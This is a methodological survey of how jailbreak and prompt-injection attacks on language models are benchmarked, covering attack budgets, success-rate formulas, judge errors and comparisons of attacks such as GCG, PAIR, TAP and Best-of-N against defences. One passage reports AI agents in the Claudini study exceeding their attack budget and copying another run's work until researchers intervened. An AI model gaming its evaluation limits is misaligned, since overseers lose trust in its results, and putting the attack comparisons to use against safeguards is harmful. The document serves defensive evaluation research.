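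Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that suit a particular defence. They decided against choosing attacks for each defence because readers could suspect cherry-picking, and against testing every attack on every defence because of the cost.

A realistic attacker may still change methods. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticised AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers, because simple detectors could spot nearly all the images it altered. In the same tests, other existing attacks did better once a detector was in place. An attacker who noticed the detector would presumably switch to one of them. Realism is therefore a good reason to limit the attacker's access and number of tries, but a weaker reason to forbid changes of method.

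Benchmarks can also adapt attacks with a small query budget. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests prompt injection, creates new attacks for each combination of model and defence. On GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks but only 72% of the adapted ones. The 28% that got through is far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues got past PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two tests used different models, tasks and budgets, so neither figure is PIGuard's true failure rate. Some of the ten defences in *AutoDojo* still gave protection, especially those that restrict what the whole system can do.

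### Separate columns for general and tailored attacks

A benchmark can serve both purposes by reporting the two kinds of attack separately. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that does this for defended image classifiers. One column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence and needs no manual tuning for each model. Another gives the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, including adaptive ones. The software warns when AutoAttack's result may be unreliable, and the organisers then encourage adaptive tests.

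On that leaderboard, the two columns differed by at most 0.06 percentage points for the top three entries shown in the paper. But Croce and colleagues achieved this partly by excluding defences that standard attacks handle badly, such as randomised classifiers and those without usable gradients. Equivalent rules for language models would exclude SmoothLLM and many paraphrasers. A jailbreak benchmark that accepts such defences would probably show much larger gaps between the columns, and the general column alone would be a poor guide to the worst case.

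Even so, it is better to report general and tailored attacks in separate columns than to mix them in one. Readers can use the general column to compare defences under the same test, and the tailored column to check whether a defence with a low general ASR also withstands attacks designed for it. A high tailored ASR should rule out a claim of strong robustness, even if the general ASR is low.

A column for the best attack found so far is biased against famous defences, because they attract more attackers and so their ASR tends to rise with time. An obscure defence can keep a low ASR because nobody has tried to break it. The column should list who attempted the attack, what they knew and how much work they did, and readers shouldn't use it to rank defences.

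Results from tailored attacks are comparable only if the experimenter puts equal effort into each target. This extends the equal-tuning rule for hardened checkpoints from numerical settings to the design of the attack. Each target, including the undefended model, gets the same number of trial versions of the attack, the same computation and the same kind of information, such as the paper and code. The final test again uses new requests.

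Human effort is hard to equalise. A week of attacks by someone who has broken ten defences is a stronger test than a week of attacks by a beginner, and a researcher who attacks two defences can use what they learned on the first against the second. Effort also depends on incentives, and the developers of a defence, who know it best, have little reason to keep attacking it once the results look good. Nasr and colleagues suggest that developers try to break their defence by hand anyway, then release the code and an easy way for others to try.

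### Can software do the adapting?

If software designed the attacks, every defence could get the same amount of effort. Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that no automated tool could do this comprehensively. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that they had broken completely, and it could not run on some of the others. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) automated a narrower kind of adaptation. It adjusted an existing search by choosing better starting points for each image classifier and spending fewer steps on images that were hard to attack, but it did not devise a new attack for each defence.

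Language model agents can now write the attack code. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents such as Claude Code a library of more than 30 published white-box attacks, with their results, and a program that tests new ones. The agent repeatedly proposes a change, writes the code, runs it and uses the score to choose its next change. It designs search algorithms like GCG, and those algorithms then search for the attack strings. Each attack gets a fixed amount of computation, and the final tests use requests that the agent did not see.

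In one experiment, the agent developed attacks directly against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It used a single harmful request over 100 rounds. On 40 new requests, the best attacks from two independent runs got 75% and 80% past the filter, compared with 48% for the best published attack. The researchers picked the best attack from each run by its success on those same 40 requests, so the two figures are probably somewhat too high. Getting a harmful request past the filter is also only part of jailbreaking the model behind it.

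A second experiment tested whether the agent's attacks work beyond the models used to develop them. The agent developed them on three small models by trying to force the models to produce random strings of tokens. The researchers then ran the attacks on Meta SecAlign, the hardened model from the prompt injection tests. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version, while the best published attack succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. This was a serious baseline, since the tuning program had 100 trials for each of 25 attacks, but it tuned on one model while the agent used three.

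Nobody had adapted the agent's attacks to Meta SecAlign, so the 100% result against it came from a better general attack. The filter experiment is closer to tailoring, because the agent developed its attack on the filter itself. *Claudini* therefore has results for both columns of a table that separates general attacks from tailored ones.

Automation makes the effort put into an attack more repeatable than the attack itself. The two runs against the filter reached similar success rates with quite different algorithms. Results also depend on which agent is used and what it starts with. An agent that began with only GCG and internet access did much worse than the same agent with the full library. Repeating the procedure requires the same agent, library, instructions, number of rounds and amount of computation, and may be impossible once a company withdraws the agent's model.

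The agents also broke the rules of the test. Late in one run, the agent began using longer attack strings than the budget allowed and starting each search from the previous best answer. This improved its score on the development request but not on new ones. Another agent copied ideas from a second run on the same computers, and the researchers had to stop it and return to an earlier point in the run. The test software therefore has to enforce the limits and prevent the agent from accessing the held-out requests.

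*Claudini* argues that attacks of this kind should be the minimum test for any new defence. That seems reasonable for hardened checkpoints with public weights. Real attackers could also produce an attack that a program can generate in a fixed number of rounds, so a defence that fails against it cannot be called robust. Passing the test would be much weaker evidence about a defence, because the agents mostly recombined existing methods. All their attacks also need gradients, so the experiments do not cover defences that use paraphrasing or voting, or models that users can reach only through a company's interface.

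A trained attacker model could fill part of that gap. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI trained for prompt injection by having it attack many defender models while they learned to resist it. The paper reports that the attacker also works on defenders and tasks outside its training, and that it finds more successful attacks than human testers, which the weaker search of 2025 did not. These are OpenAI's own results, and the training used about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. Few other groups could repeat that training, but a benchmark that ran the same trained attacker against every target would have a much stronger general attack than a fixed set of templates.

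## How can attack budgets be made equal?

Comparing targets by running the same attack against each is fair only if the attack gets the same budget every time. When one harmful answer is enough for success, extra tries can raise the ASR but not lower it. A 90% ASR after five tries per request indicates a very different risk from a 90% ASR after 5,000, so an ASR reported without its budget is incomplete.

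JailbreakBench shows how far budgets can differ. On Vicuna, an open model from 2023, Chao and colleagues report that GCG used an average of about 256,000 queries per request and PAIR used 34, with ASRs of 80% and 69%. GCG's figure comes from 500 steps with 512 candidate suffixes each. Most of these queries only measure how likely the target is to give the agreeable opening, while each PAIR query produces a full answer. GCG used 17 million tokens and PAIR used 12,000, so GCG used about 7,500 times as many queries but only about 1,400 times as many tokens.

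These counts leave out some of the work. Prompt with RS averaged only two queries against Vicuna, partly because it starts from a hand-optimised template and a suffix found in advance. Chao and colleagues do not count the queries used to find either. They also give no query counts for the AIM template or for transferred GCG prompts, because it is unclear how to count them.

### Success within a fixed number of calls

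He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose giving every black-box attack the same maximum number of target calls, B. For request i, let s_i(B) be 1 if any of the first B calls gets a harmful answer and 0 if none does. With n requests,

ASR@B = (1/n) Σ s_i(B).

Calculating this for every budget from 1 to B gives a curve that can only stay level or rise. A second measure is the average number of target calls:

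ATC_B = (1/n) Σ c_i(B),

where c_i(B) is the number of the first successful call, or B if every call fails. Suppose an attack with a limit of ten calls succeeds on one request at the second call, on another at the sixth, and never on a third. ASR@5 is 33%, ASR@10 is 67%, and the average number of calls is (2 + 6 + 10)/3 = 6.

Refusals and blocked answers count as calls, as do answers that an attack collects from the target while warming up. A batch request for five answers counts as five calls. Blocked answers can use up much of a budget. When He and colleagues tried their new attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the service's filter blocked 40% of the calls.

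He and colleagues tested 11 attacks with up to 100 calls per request. Three use sets of fixed templates, one is Best-of-N, and seven rely on an attacker model. The targets were four open models from 2024 and 2025 and GPT-4o. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 200 HarmBench requests, TAP led Best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% after 100.

TAP's early lead amounts to 34 requests and is unlikely to be chance. Best-of-N's later lead is only nine requests, and He and colleagues themselves warn against ranking attacks on small gaps at a single budget. But the same reversal appears in the averages over all five models on JailbreakBench's 100 requests:

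| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 33.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% | 77.2% |

(Rainbow Teaming keeps a collection of varied attack prompts and has a model rewrite them.)

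TAP does better than Best-of-N with few calls, probably because it prunes weak prompts. Best-of-N wastes many calls, but its random variations keep producing new successes. A paper that allowed only ten calls would therefore rank TAP higher, while one that allowed 100 would rank Best-of-N higher.

ReNeLLM leads at every budget in the table, but not on every model. On GPT-5, with 20 calls and a different judge, TAP reached 50% and ReNeLLM 31%.

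The average number of calls depends partly on how often an attack fails, because every failed request counts as B calls. On Llama-3.1-8B the averages were 16.2 for TAP and 27.4 for Best-of-N. TAP failed on 8.5% of requests, and these failures account for 8.5 of its 16.2 calls. TAP failed more often than Best-of-N, but on the requests where each attack succeeded, TAP needed about eight calls and Best-of-N about 24.

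A few published averages do not fit the definition. With a different attacker model, TAP succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-4o and reportedly averaged 18.1 calls. The 29% that failed should alone bring the average to at least 29. Some searches may have stopped early and been recorded at their actual length.

Making budgets equal can also mean changing the attacks. PAIR normally runs 30 short loops of at most three rounds, but He et al. ran it as a single loop of up to 100 rounds. The 54.4% result therefore comes from an unusual version of PAIR, and the default might do better or worse with about the same number of calls. The figure for five calls also comes from the start of a search set up for 100, and an attacker who knew they had only five might choose different settings.

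### Counting operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack's cost in arithmetic operations, which also makes it possible to compare GCG with black-box attacks. They use a standard approximation for one forward pass, meaning one run of text through a model:

cost ≈ 2NL

A forward pass takes about 2NL floating-point operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as many.

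The cost of one attack step is the sum over all the models involved. With subscripts M for the target model, A for the attacker model and J for the judge, the three attacks in their study cost:

- Templates: 2 N_M L_gen + 2 N_J L_J
- PAIR: the same, plus 2 N_A L_A
- GCG: 131 × 2 N_M L_opt + 2 N_M L_gen + 2 N_J L_J

L_gen is the length of the target's answer, and L_opt is the length of the request plus the attack suffix. L_A is the amount of text the attacker model processes, and L_J is the amount the judge processes. The 131 is 128 candidate suffixes plus an allowance of three forward passes for the gradient and related work.

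Ehghaghi and colleagues then draw a risk-compute curve. For each limit on the number of steps, they plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average number of operations used per request. The compute to 50% risk is the average number of operations at the lowest step limit where the attack has succeeded on at least half of the requests. If the attack doesn't reach half within the ten steps allowed, the value is infinite.

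The following results are for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from 2024, on HarmBench. Compute is in trillions of operations per request.

| Attack | Cost to 50%, 0.5B model | Cost to 50%, 7B model | ASR after ten steps, 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 94% |

On the 7B model, GCG needed about 18 times as many operations as templates did to succeed on half of the requests. The formula explains most of this gap. With 100 tokens of request and suffix, scoring the candidates and computing the gradient takes 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100, or about 180 trillion, operations per step. Generating a 250-token answer takes about 3.5 trillion. Giving both attacks ten steps therefore gives GCG much more computation.

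Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives much more protection against GCG than against templates, because the compute required rose 20-fold for GCG between the two model sizes and only 2.8-fold for templates. Part of this difference comes from including the judge's compute. The same 8-billion-parameter judge processes every answer, whatever the size of the target. A 250-token answer from the 0.5B model takes about 0.25 trillion operations, so nearly all of the 8.2 trillion for templates must come from the judge. Because this large amount is fixed, the total for templates rises much less than the target's own compute.

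The published totals also don't match the text lengths given in the paper. Ehghaghi and colleagues put the judge's average input at 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. At 1,800 tokens, a single judge call would take about 29 trillion operations, more than three times the published total of 8.2 trillion. That total would fit an input of about 500 tokens, so the stated lengths may be in characters. GCG uses far more compute than templates on the 7B model under either reading, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

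The computation budget, like the number of target calls, can change rankings, including those of targets. When Ehghaghi and colleagues ran PAIR on Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version, SafeRL, the original model was harder to jailbreak at low budgets, but SafeRL was harder to jailbreak at higher ones. A developer who tested only one budget could wrongly conclude that the safety training had helped at every budget or at none.

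### Calls or operations?

He and colleagues prefer target calls because every black-box attack has to make them and anyone can count them. Calls to a commercial service are also scarce, because providers limit how quickly customers can send requests and may warn or suspend accounts that repeatedly send harmful ones. The number of operations a closed service performs is hard even to estimate, since outsiders usually don't know how many parameters the model has.

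But counting target calls leaves out everything the attacker does elsewhere. On Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM reached 60% success with a limit of one target call per request, but it used an average of 17.5 attacker-model calls to prepare that prompt. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls to reach the same success rate, but it used only 7.1 attacker-model calls on average. ReNeLLM is therefore the better attack for someone worried about suspension, while PAIR may suit someone paying for an attacker model.

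An attack can also test its prompts on other models first. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that writes 1,000 prompts for each HarmBench request and samples five answers to each prompt from each of two open models. It then sends the 30 most successful prompts to the target. Under He and colleagues' rules, this would use at most 30 target calls per request, and the 10,000 answers from the open models would not count. With 250-token answers from 8-billion-parameter models, generating those answers would take about 40,000 trillion operations, a hundred times what GCG needed to reach 50% on the 7B Qwen model.

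Counting operations would reveal that effort, but it treats all operations as interchangeable. An attacker can run a trillion operations on a rented graphics processor without the target's provider noticing, but using the same number on calls to the target could get the account suspended. Operation counts also predict waiting time poorly, because GCG can score many candidates in parallel while PAIR has to wait for each answer before writing its next prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss such practical limits. Neither measure covers the human work of writing templates, such as the eight in CodeAttack, which disguise requests as programming tasks and reached 95.5% on Llama-3.1-8B without an attacker model.

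Even when a budget covers only the attacker model, the choice of unit can change the result, because budgets that are equal in queries may be unequal in tokens. Hu and colleagues compared their attack with PAIR at equal numbers of attacker-model queries and at equal numbers of tokens, counting each output token as three. Against GPT-4o, PAIR's success rate was 56.5% with equal queries and 39.0% with equal tokens, while their own attack reached 98.0% in both comparisons. PAIR sends its attacker model a growing history of failed attempts, so its queries probably use more tokens.

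The toolbox *AdversariaLLM* records forward passes, elapsed time and operations separately instead of choosing a single unit. It also separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample answers to it. Best-of-N uses little compute to find prompts and a lot to sample answers, while GCG does the opposite. Keeping these records takes hardly any extra work and lets readers compare attacks by whichever measure matters to them.

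A benchmark still needs one limit that ends each run. Target calls are the better limit for attacks on a commercial service, because providers can restrict them and anyone can check the count. They work badly for white-box attacks, because if only generated answers count, a GCG run that scores 256,000 candidates and submits one final prompt counts as one call. Operations are the better limit when GCG is one of the attacks, as long as the paper also reports how many answers each attack got from the target.

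### When one call runs the model ten times

An attack that makes 100 target calls uses 100 generations against an undefended model or a hardened checkpoint, but 1,000 against SmoothLLM set to ten copies. If a wrapper generates n answers per call, a budget of G generations allows G/n calls.

He and colleagues did not test a wrapper like SmoothLLM, and their rule is ambiguous about how to count its responses. They count every independently generated response that the attack obtains from the target. Each call counts as one response if the target is the whole of SmoothLLM, but as ten if the target is the model inside it. A count of forward passes, as in *AdversariaLLM*, would include the passes used to generate all ten.

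The choice matters a great deal, as a deliberately useless wrapper shows. Suppose it makes the model answer each prompt ten times with greedy decoding, gets ten identical answers and returns one of them. It gives no protection, so every attack should succeed as often as it does without the wrapper. With a budget of 100 generations, however, each attack gets only ten calls. The average results from He and colleagues on JailbreakBench show what would happen:

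| Attack | 100 target calls | 100 generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReNeLLM | 99.4% | 92.4% |
| Best-of-N | 78.6% | 38.4% |
| TAP | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| PAIR | 54.4% | 36.8% |

If the attack budget were measured in generations, this wrapper would appear to halve Best-of-N's success rate, and a more wasteful wrapper would score even better. A wrapper that generated 100 identical answers per call would leave the attacker only one call.

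The unit used to measure the budget can also reverse which looks safer, a wrapper or a checkpoint. As a hypothetical example, suppose that calls are independent, and that each call has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer from hardened checkpoint H and a 2% chance from ten-copy wrapper W.

| Budget per request | Checkpoint H | Wrapper W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 target calls | 63% | 87% |
| 100 generations | 63% | 18% |
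| 1,000 generations | over 99.9% | 87% |

H is safer when the number of target calls is equal, but W appears safer at either budget when the number of generations is equal. An attacker who can send 100 prompts to either system is more likely to succeed against W, so the ranking by target calls is the relevant one for that attacker.

### Who pays for the extra generations?

On a hosted service, the provider runs the wrapper. An attacker sends one prompt and receives one answer, which a request limit would normally count as one request. If the provider charges only for the prompt and the returned answer, it pays for the other nine generations itself. It could instead cover their cost by raising prices for all users, including ordinary ones. An attacker with a fixed amount of money could then afford fewer calls, and a comparison at equal spending would be reasonable. That comparison should use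 the actual price per call, since the number of generations is only a rough guide to it.

An attacker who downloads an open model can avoid running all ten of SmoothLLM's generations by attacking the model without the wrapper. The extra computation matters mainly to an attacker who builds a private copy of a hosted system to rehearse on. That attacker runs ten generations per rehearsal but makes far fewer calls to the real service.

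The researchers who run the benchmark also have to pay for the calls. PAIR sends up to 90 prompts per request by default, so a test with 100 requests can take 9,000 generations on a checkpoint and 90,000 on a ten-copy wrapper. To save money, a small group might make fewer calls to the wrapper, but this would give the wrapper an easier test. Lowering the limit for every target would keep the comparison fair, but it would then cover only weaker attackers. If the budgets do differ, researchers who have results for every call can still compare the targets at the highest budget that all of them received.

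Operation counts can also misstate the attacker's effort. Adding up every operation inside the wrapper gives the total computation used in the test, but the attacker's share is smaller if the provider runs most of it. The attacker's operations and the defended system's can be reported in separate columns, so that the useless wrapper raises only the defended system's count.

### What the defence costs on harmless prompts

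A defence runs on harmless prompts as well as attacks, and on most services harmless prompts are far more common. Chao and colleagues note that some of the defences in JailbreakBench make inference substantially slower and that readers should take this into account, but their main table of defence results lists only attack success rates.

The 2NL formula gives a rough estimate of the compute required. The example here uses a harmless 100-token prompt and a 150-token answer (JailbreakBench's default length) from Vicuna-13B. Both defences below use the 7-billion-parameter Llama Guard as their internal safety check. The estimates leave out Llama Guard's own instructions, which would add to the compute.

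| Defence | Work for one harmless prompt | Trillions of operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | One answer | 6.5 |
| Erase-and-check, up to 20 deletions | 21 safety checks and one answer | 33 |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | Ten answers and ten safety checks | 100 |

By this estimate, erase-and-check uses about five times as much compute per answer, although the main model still generates only once, so counting generations would leave out all of the extra compute. SmoothLLM uses about 15 times as much. Running the copies or checks in parallel can keep the user's wait short, but the provider still needs the hardware.

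A hardened checkpoint costs about as much per answer as an undefended model with the same number of parameters, and its developers pay for the extra training only once. A wrapper needs little or no training but adds a cost to every prompt, so a checkpoint becomes cheaper relative to a wrapper as the number of users grows.

The defender's cost should not change the attacker's budget, but it does affect which defence is worth using. If SmoothLLM and a checkpoint had the same ASR after 100 target calls, the checkpoint would be the better choice for a busy service, provided it answered harmless prompts equally well. If SmoothLLM had the lower ASR, the provider would need to consider whether the same money could buy more protection another way, such as with a larger safety filter.

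## When can two success rates stand in the same table?

Two attacks with equal budgets can still have attack success rates (ASRs) that measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive for two years on a new drug and 40% survive for three years on the old one, these figures don't show that the new drug is better.

An ASR is an estimate of an underlying probability, namely how often an attack succeeds on requests of a certain kind under certain conditions. To define that probability, a paper has to say what counts as success, which requests it covers, and what the attacker knows and can do. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions:

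- Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival fail this condition however large the trial is.
- Measurement validity means that each ASR is an accurate estimate of its own probability. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on another breaks this condition.

Their main example comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. It sends the plain request under 49 decoding settings, collects eight answers from each, and keeps the one that a scoring model rates most harmful. On Llama-2-13B, they reported a success rate of 89% for this attack and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective. But the 89% is based on the most harmful of 392 answers to each request, while the 31% is based on a single answer to GCG's final prompt. If each answer has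 a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. A fairer test would judge GCG on 392 answers too, using 392 of the 500 suffixes it passes through during its search.

Two success rates may not be comparable even if the attack has the same name. Prompt with RS (random search) succeeded on 90% of requests against Llama-2-7B in JailbreakBench, but on only 2% in tests by Luo and Han, who used the same 100 requests. JailbreakBench ran the random search on Llama-2, whereas Luo and Han sent a ready-made template and suffix up to 15 times. They also used a different judge and system prompt, but the missing search is the most likely reason for most of the gap.

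### Three formulas called ASR

Luo and Han list three formulas that papers use under the same name. As before, D is the set of requests and I is 1 for a success.

- Average over N attempts: ASR_avg = Σ_d Σ_n I(Q_d,n) / (|D| · N)
- Any success in N attempts: ASR@N = Σ_d maxₙ I(Q_d,n) / |D|
- Any success among V variants of the attack: ASR_ens = Σ_d maxᵥ I(Q_d,v) / |D|

The following invented data cover five requests. The experimenter sends template A three times and templates B and C once each.

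| Request | A, try 1 | A, try 2 | A, try 3 | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Template A succeeds in 5 of its 15 attempts, so ASR_avg is 33%. It succeeds at least once on requests 1, 2 and 4, so ASR@3 is 60%. With one try of each template, the attacker succeeds on every request except request 2, so ASR_ens is 80%. A paper could truthfully report any of these figures as "the ASR".

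The gap between the success rate per attempt and the rate over several attempts can be just as large in real data. In Luo and Han's tests, the ready-made Prompt with RS attack succeeded in 12% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4, but at least once in 15 attempts on 44% of requests. On Vicuna, the persona templates AIM and DevMode succeeded in 90% and 66% of attempts. Counting any success in five attempts raises those rates to 100% and 99%, which leaves almost no difference between them.

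The chance of at least one success depends on how successes are spread over the requests, as well as on the average success rate. Suppose 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The average is 20%, and so is the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 attempts. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the average is still 20%, but nearly all requests succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they repeated part of Huang and colleagues' experiment. Average success stayed near 20% under most decoding settings, while the share of requests with any success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

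Repeating a plain request is a strong baseline for any attack that counts its best attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 attacks reached 88% on the same model, with a different judge. The 83% may be somewhat too high, because a request counts as a success if the judge wrongly marks even one of its 50 answers as successful.

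### Judge errors matter most when successes are rare

Chao and colleagues chose JailbreakBench's judge, Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, after comparing six candidates with human labels on 300 responses. The chosen judge called 11.6% of the harmless responses harmful (its false-positive rate, or FPR) and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones (its false-negative rate, or FNR). If α is the true ASR with one attempt per request, the expected measured ASR is

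ASR = (1 − FNR) · α + FPR · (1 − α).

With this judge's error rates, that becomes 0.116 + 0.829α.

| True ASR | Expected measured ASR | Share of counted successes that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 12% | 100% |
| 2% | 13% | 86% |
| 10% | 20% | 52% |
| 50% | 53% | 11% |
| 90% | 86% | 1% |

The judge's measured ASR is close to the true ASR for an undefended model with a true ASR of 50%. If a defence then cuts the true ASR to 2%, the measured ASR falls only to 13%, because almost every response is now harmless and could be a false positive. Most of the remaining measured successes are then false positives.

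Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

For example, a measured ASR of 20% becomes (0.20 − 0.116) / 0.829, or about 10%. The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. The published rates match 22 errors on 190 harmless responses and 6 on 110 harmful ones, and 22 out of 190 is consistent with a false-positive rate from about 7% to 17%. A measured ASR of 13% could therefore mean a true ASR anywhere from zero to about 7%.

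These error rates also come from a different mix of responses than a defended system produces. Of the 300 responses, 100 were harmless examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones, and the other 200 came from attacks on undefended models. JailbreakBench's results show that the 11.6% false positive rate can't apply everywhere, evidently because plain refusals are much easier to judge. The AIM template had an ASR of zero on Llama-2, which the correction would turn into −14%. If the judge had flagged 11.6% of the harmless responses there, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 would be about four in a million.

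Other defences may produce responses that are harder to judge. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) notes that *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found more false positives on circuit-breaker models than on ordinary ones. Luo and Han's judge agreed with their own labels 82% of the time without defences and 90% with them. But they drew equal numbers of responses labelled as jailbroken and not jailbroken, so the 90% is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on a system where successes are rare. Their undefended sample also seems to have included experiments they picked because the labels were doubtful, which would lower the 82%.

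A judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both targets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. It misses more harmful answers from one system, which lowers the measured ASR to 46%, and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the other, which raises the measured ASR to 60%.

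Beyer and colleagues found that human and automatic judging led to different conclusions in Guan and colleagues' 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 jailbreak prompts. According to the automatic judge, o1 responded safely to about 88% of the prompts and Claude to about 79% (Beyer and colleagues read these figures off a chart), a gap that chance would rarely produce. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, which is no clear difference. Beyer and colleagues also compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found that the gap between the judges varied by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models.

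The more attempts an attack makes at each request, the more likely the judge is to count a failure as a success. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, an attack that never works would still appear to succeed on about 60% of requests after 90 attempts at each. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking successes by hand, especially for attacks that make many attempts, and checking about 100 responses for every new attack or defence. When successes are rare, checking every response that the judge flagged takes little time. Finding harmful answers that the judge missed also requires checking a sample of the unflagged responses.

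### When the defence and the judge share a model

An output filter and a judge can distort the ASR even when they are different classifiers. If they share an underlying model, they are likely to make similar mistakes even if their prompts and further training differ.

Suppose a filter and a judge each miss 10% of harmful answers. Out of 100 harmful answers, ten get past the filter. If the errors are unrelated, the judge catches nine of those ten. If the judge tends to miss the same answers as the filter, it might catch only four. The measured ASR is then less than half as high, even though the filter let through the same ten answers. A competing filter that was just as good but was built on a different model would look worse.

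The relevant figure is the judge's error rate on answers that the filter missed, so its overall error rate doesn't reveal this problem. The correction formula fails for the same reason. Human labels on answers that passed the filter would show how far the judge's errors overlap with the filter's.

The same problem can arise with hardened checkpoints. If developers use the judge to choose training examples, the model may learn to write harmful answers that the judge classifies as safe. An attack tuned on the judge can instead find harmless answers that the judge classifies as harmful. To prevent this overfitting, Chao and colleagues forbid submitted attacks and defences from using JailbreakBench's judge. Their rule doesn't cover related models, such as Llama Guard 2, which Meta built on a smaller version of Llama 3.

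### How much could be chance?

Most jailbreak benchmarks have between 100 and 500 requests, so the measured success rate is quite uncertain even if the judge makes no mistakes. With 5 successes on 100 requests, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 2% to 11%. Beyer and colleagues recommend this interval for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the true rate were at the lower end, 5 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, 5 or fewer would. Even zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%.

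When a table ranks a defence with a 5% ASR above one with 10%, the difference may be due to chance. An experimenter needs roughly 430 requests for each defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which is slightly more than the number of text requests in HarmBench. A paired comparison can reduce that number.

Ten answers to each of 100 requests are not 1,000 independent results, because some requests are easier than others. Collecting more answers gives a more precise success rate for those 100 requests, but testing whether the result holds more widely requires new requests. The confidence interval also assumes that the requests are a random sample of the harmful requests that matter, which is rarely true, and it ignores errors by the judge. It is therefore best read as a lower bound on the uncertainty in the success rate.

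Small tests can still be useful. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that attacks are expensive to run and that 50 requests are enough to show a very large effect. For example, an attack that succeeds on 48 of 50 requests is enough to reject a claim that the model is robust.

### Decoding, length and requests

Two papers that use JailbreakBench's 100 requests can still test the models differently. By default, Chao and colleagues decode greedily and stop each answer after 150 tokens. Luo and Han sample at a temperature of 1 and allow 2,048 tokens.

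Beyer and colleagues object to greedy decoding because chat services normally sample their answers. A prompt whose most probable answer is a refusal may still occasionally get a harmful one, which greedy decoding would miss. They prefer to sample several answers and judge each one separately.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend letting the model finish and judging the whole response, as a user would see it. In HarmBench, attack success rates tended to fall as answers got longer. The researchers suspect that this comes from judge errors, since adding text to a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. If they are right, using the same answer length for every model does not fully solve the problem, because the judge's errors at that length may still differ between models.

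Details that papers often leave out can substantially change the attack success rate (ASR). Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 HarmBench requests and changed one setting at a time. The ASR was 77% with the prompt format that Meta recommends, 85% with the default format in a popular software library, and 71% when they stored the weights at lower precision. Removing the system prompt cut it to 47%. Chance could explain part of the smaller differences, but not the 30-point drop.

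The choice of requests can also change an ASR considerably. PAIR's 69% on Vicuna in JailbreakBench combines 83% on requests from AdvBench, 81% on those from the 2023 competition and 58% on the new ones that Chao and colleagues wrote. They think differences in subject matter probably explain the gap. A paper that tested only the AdvBench requests would have reported 83% for the same attack on the same model. Beyer and colleagues found papers that used subsets of only 40 or 50 requests, often without saying how they chose them.

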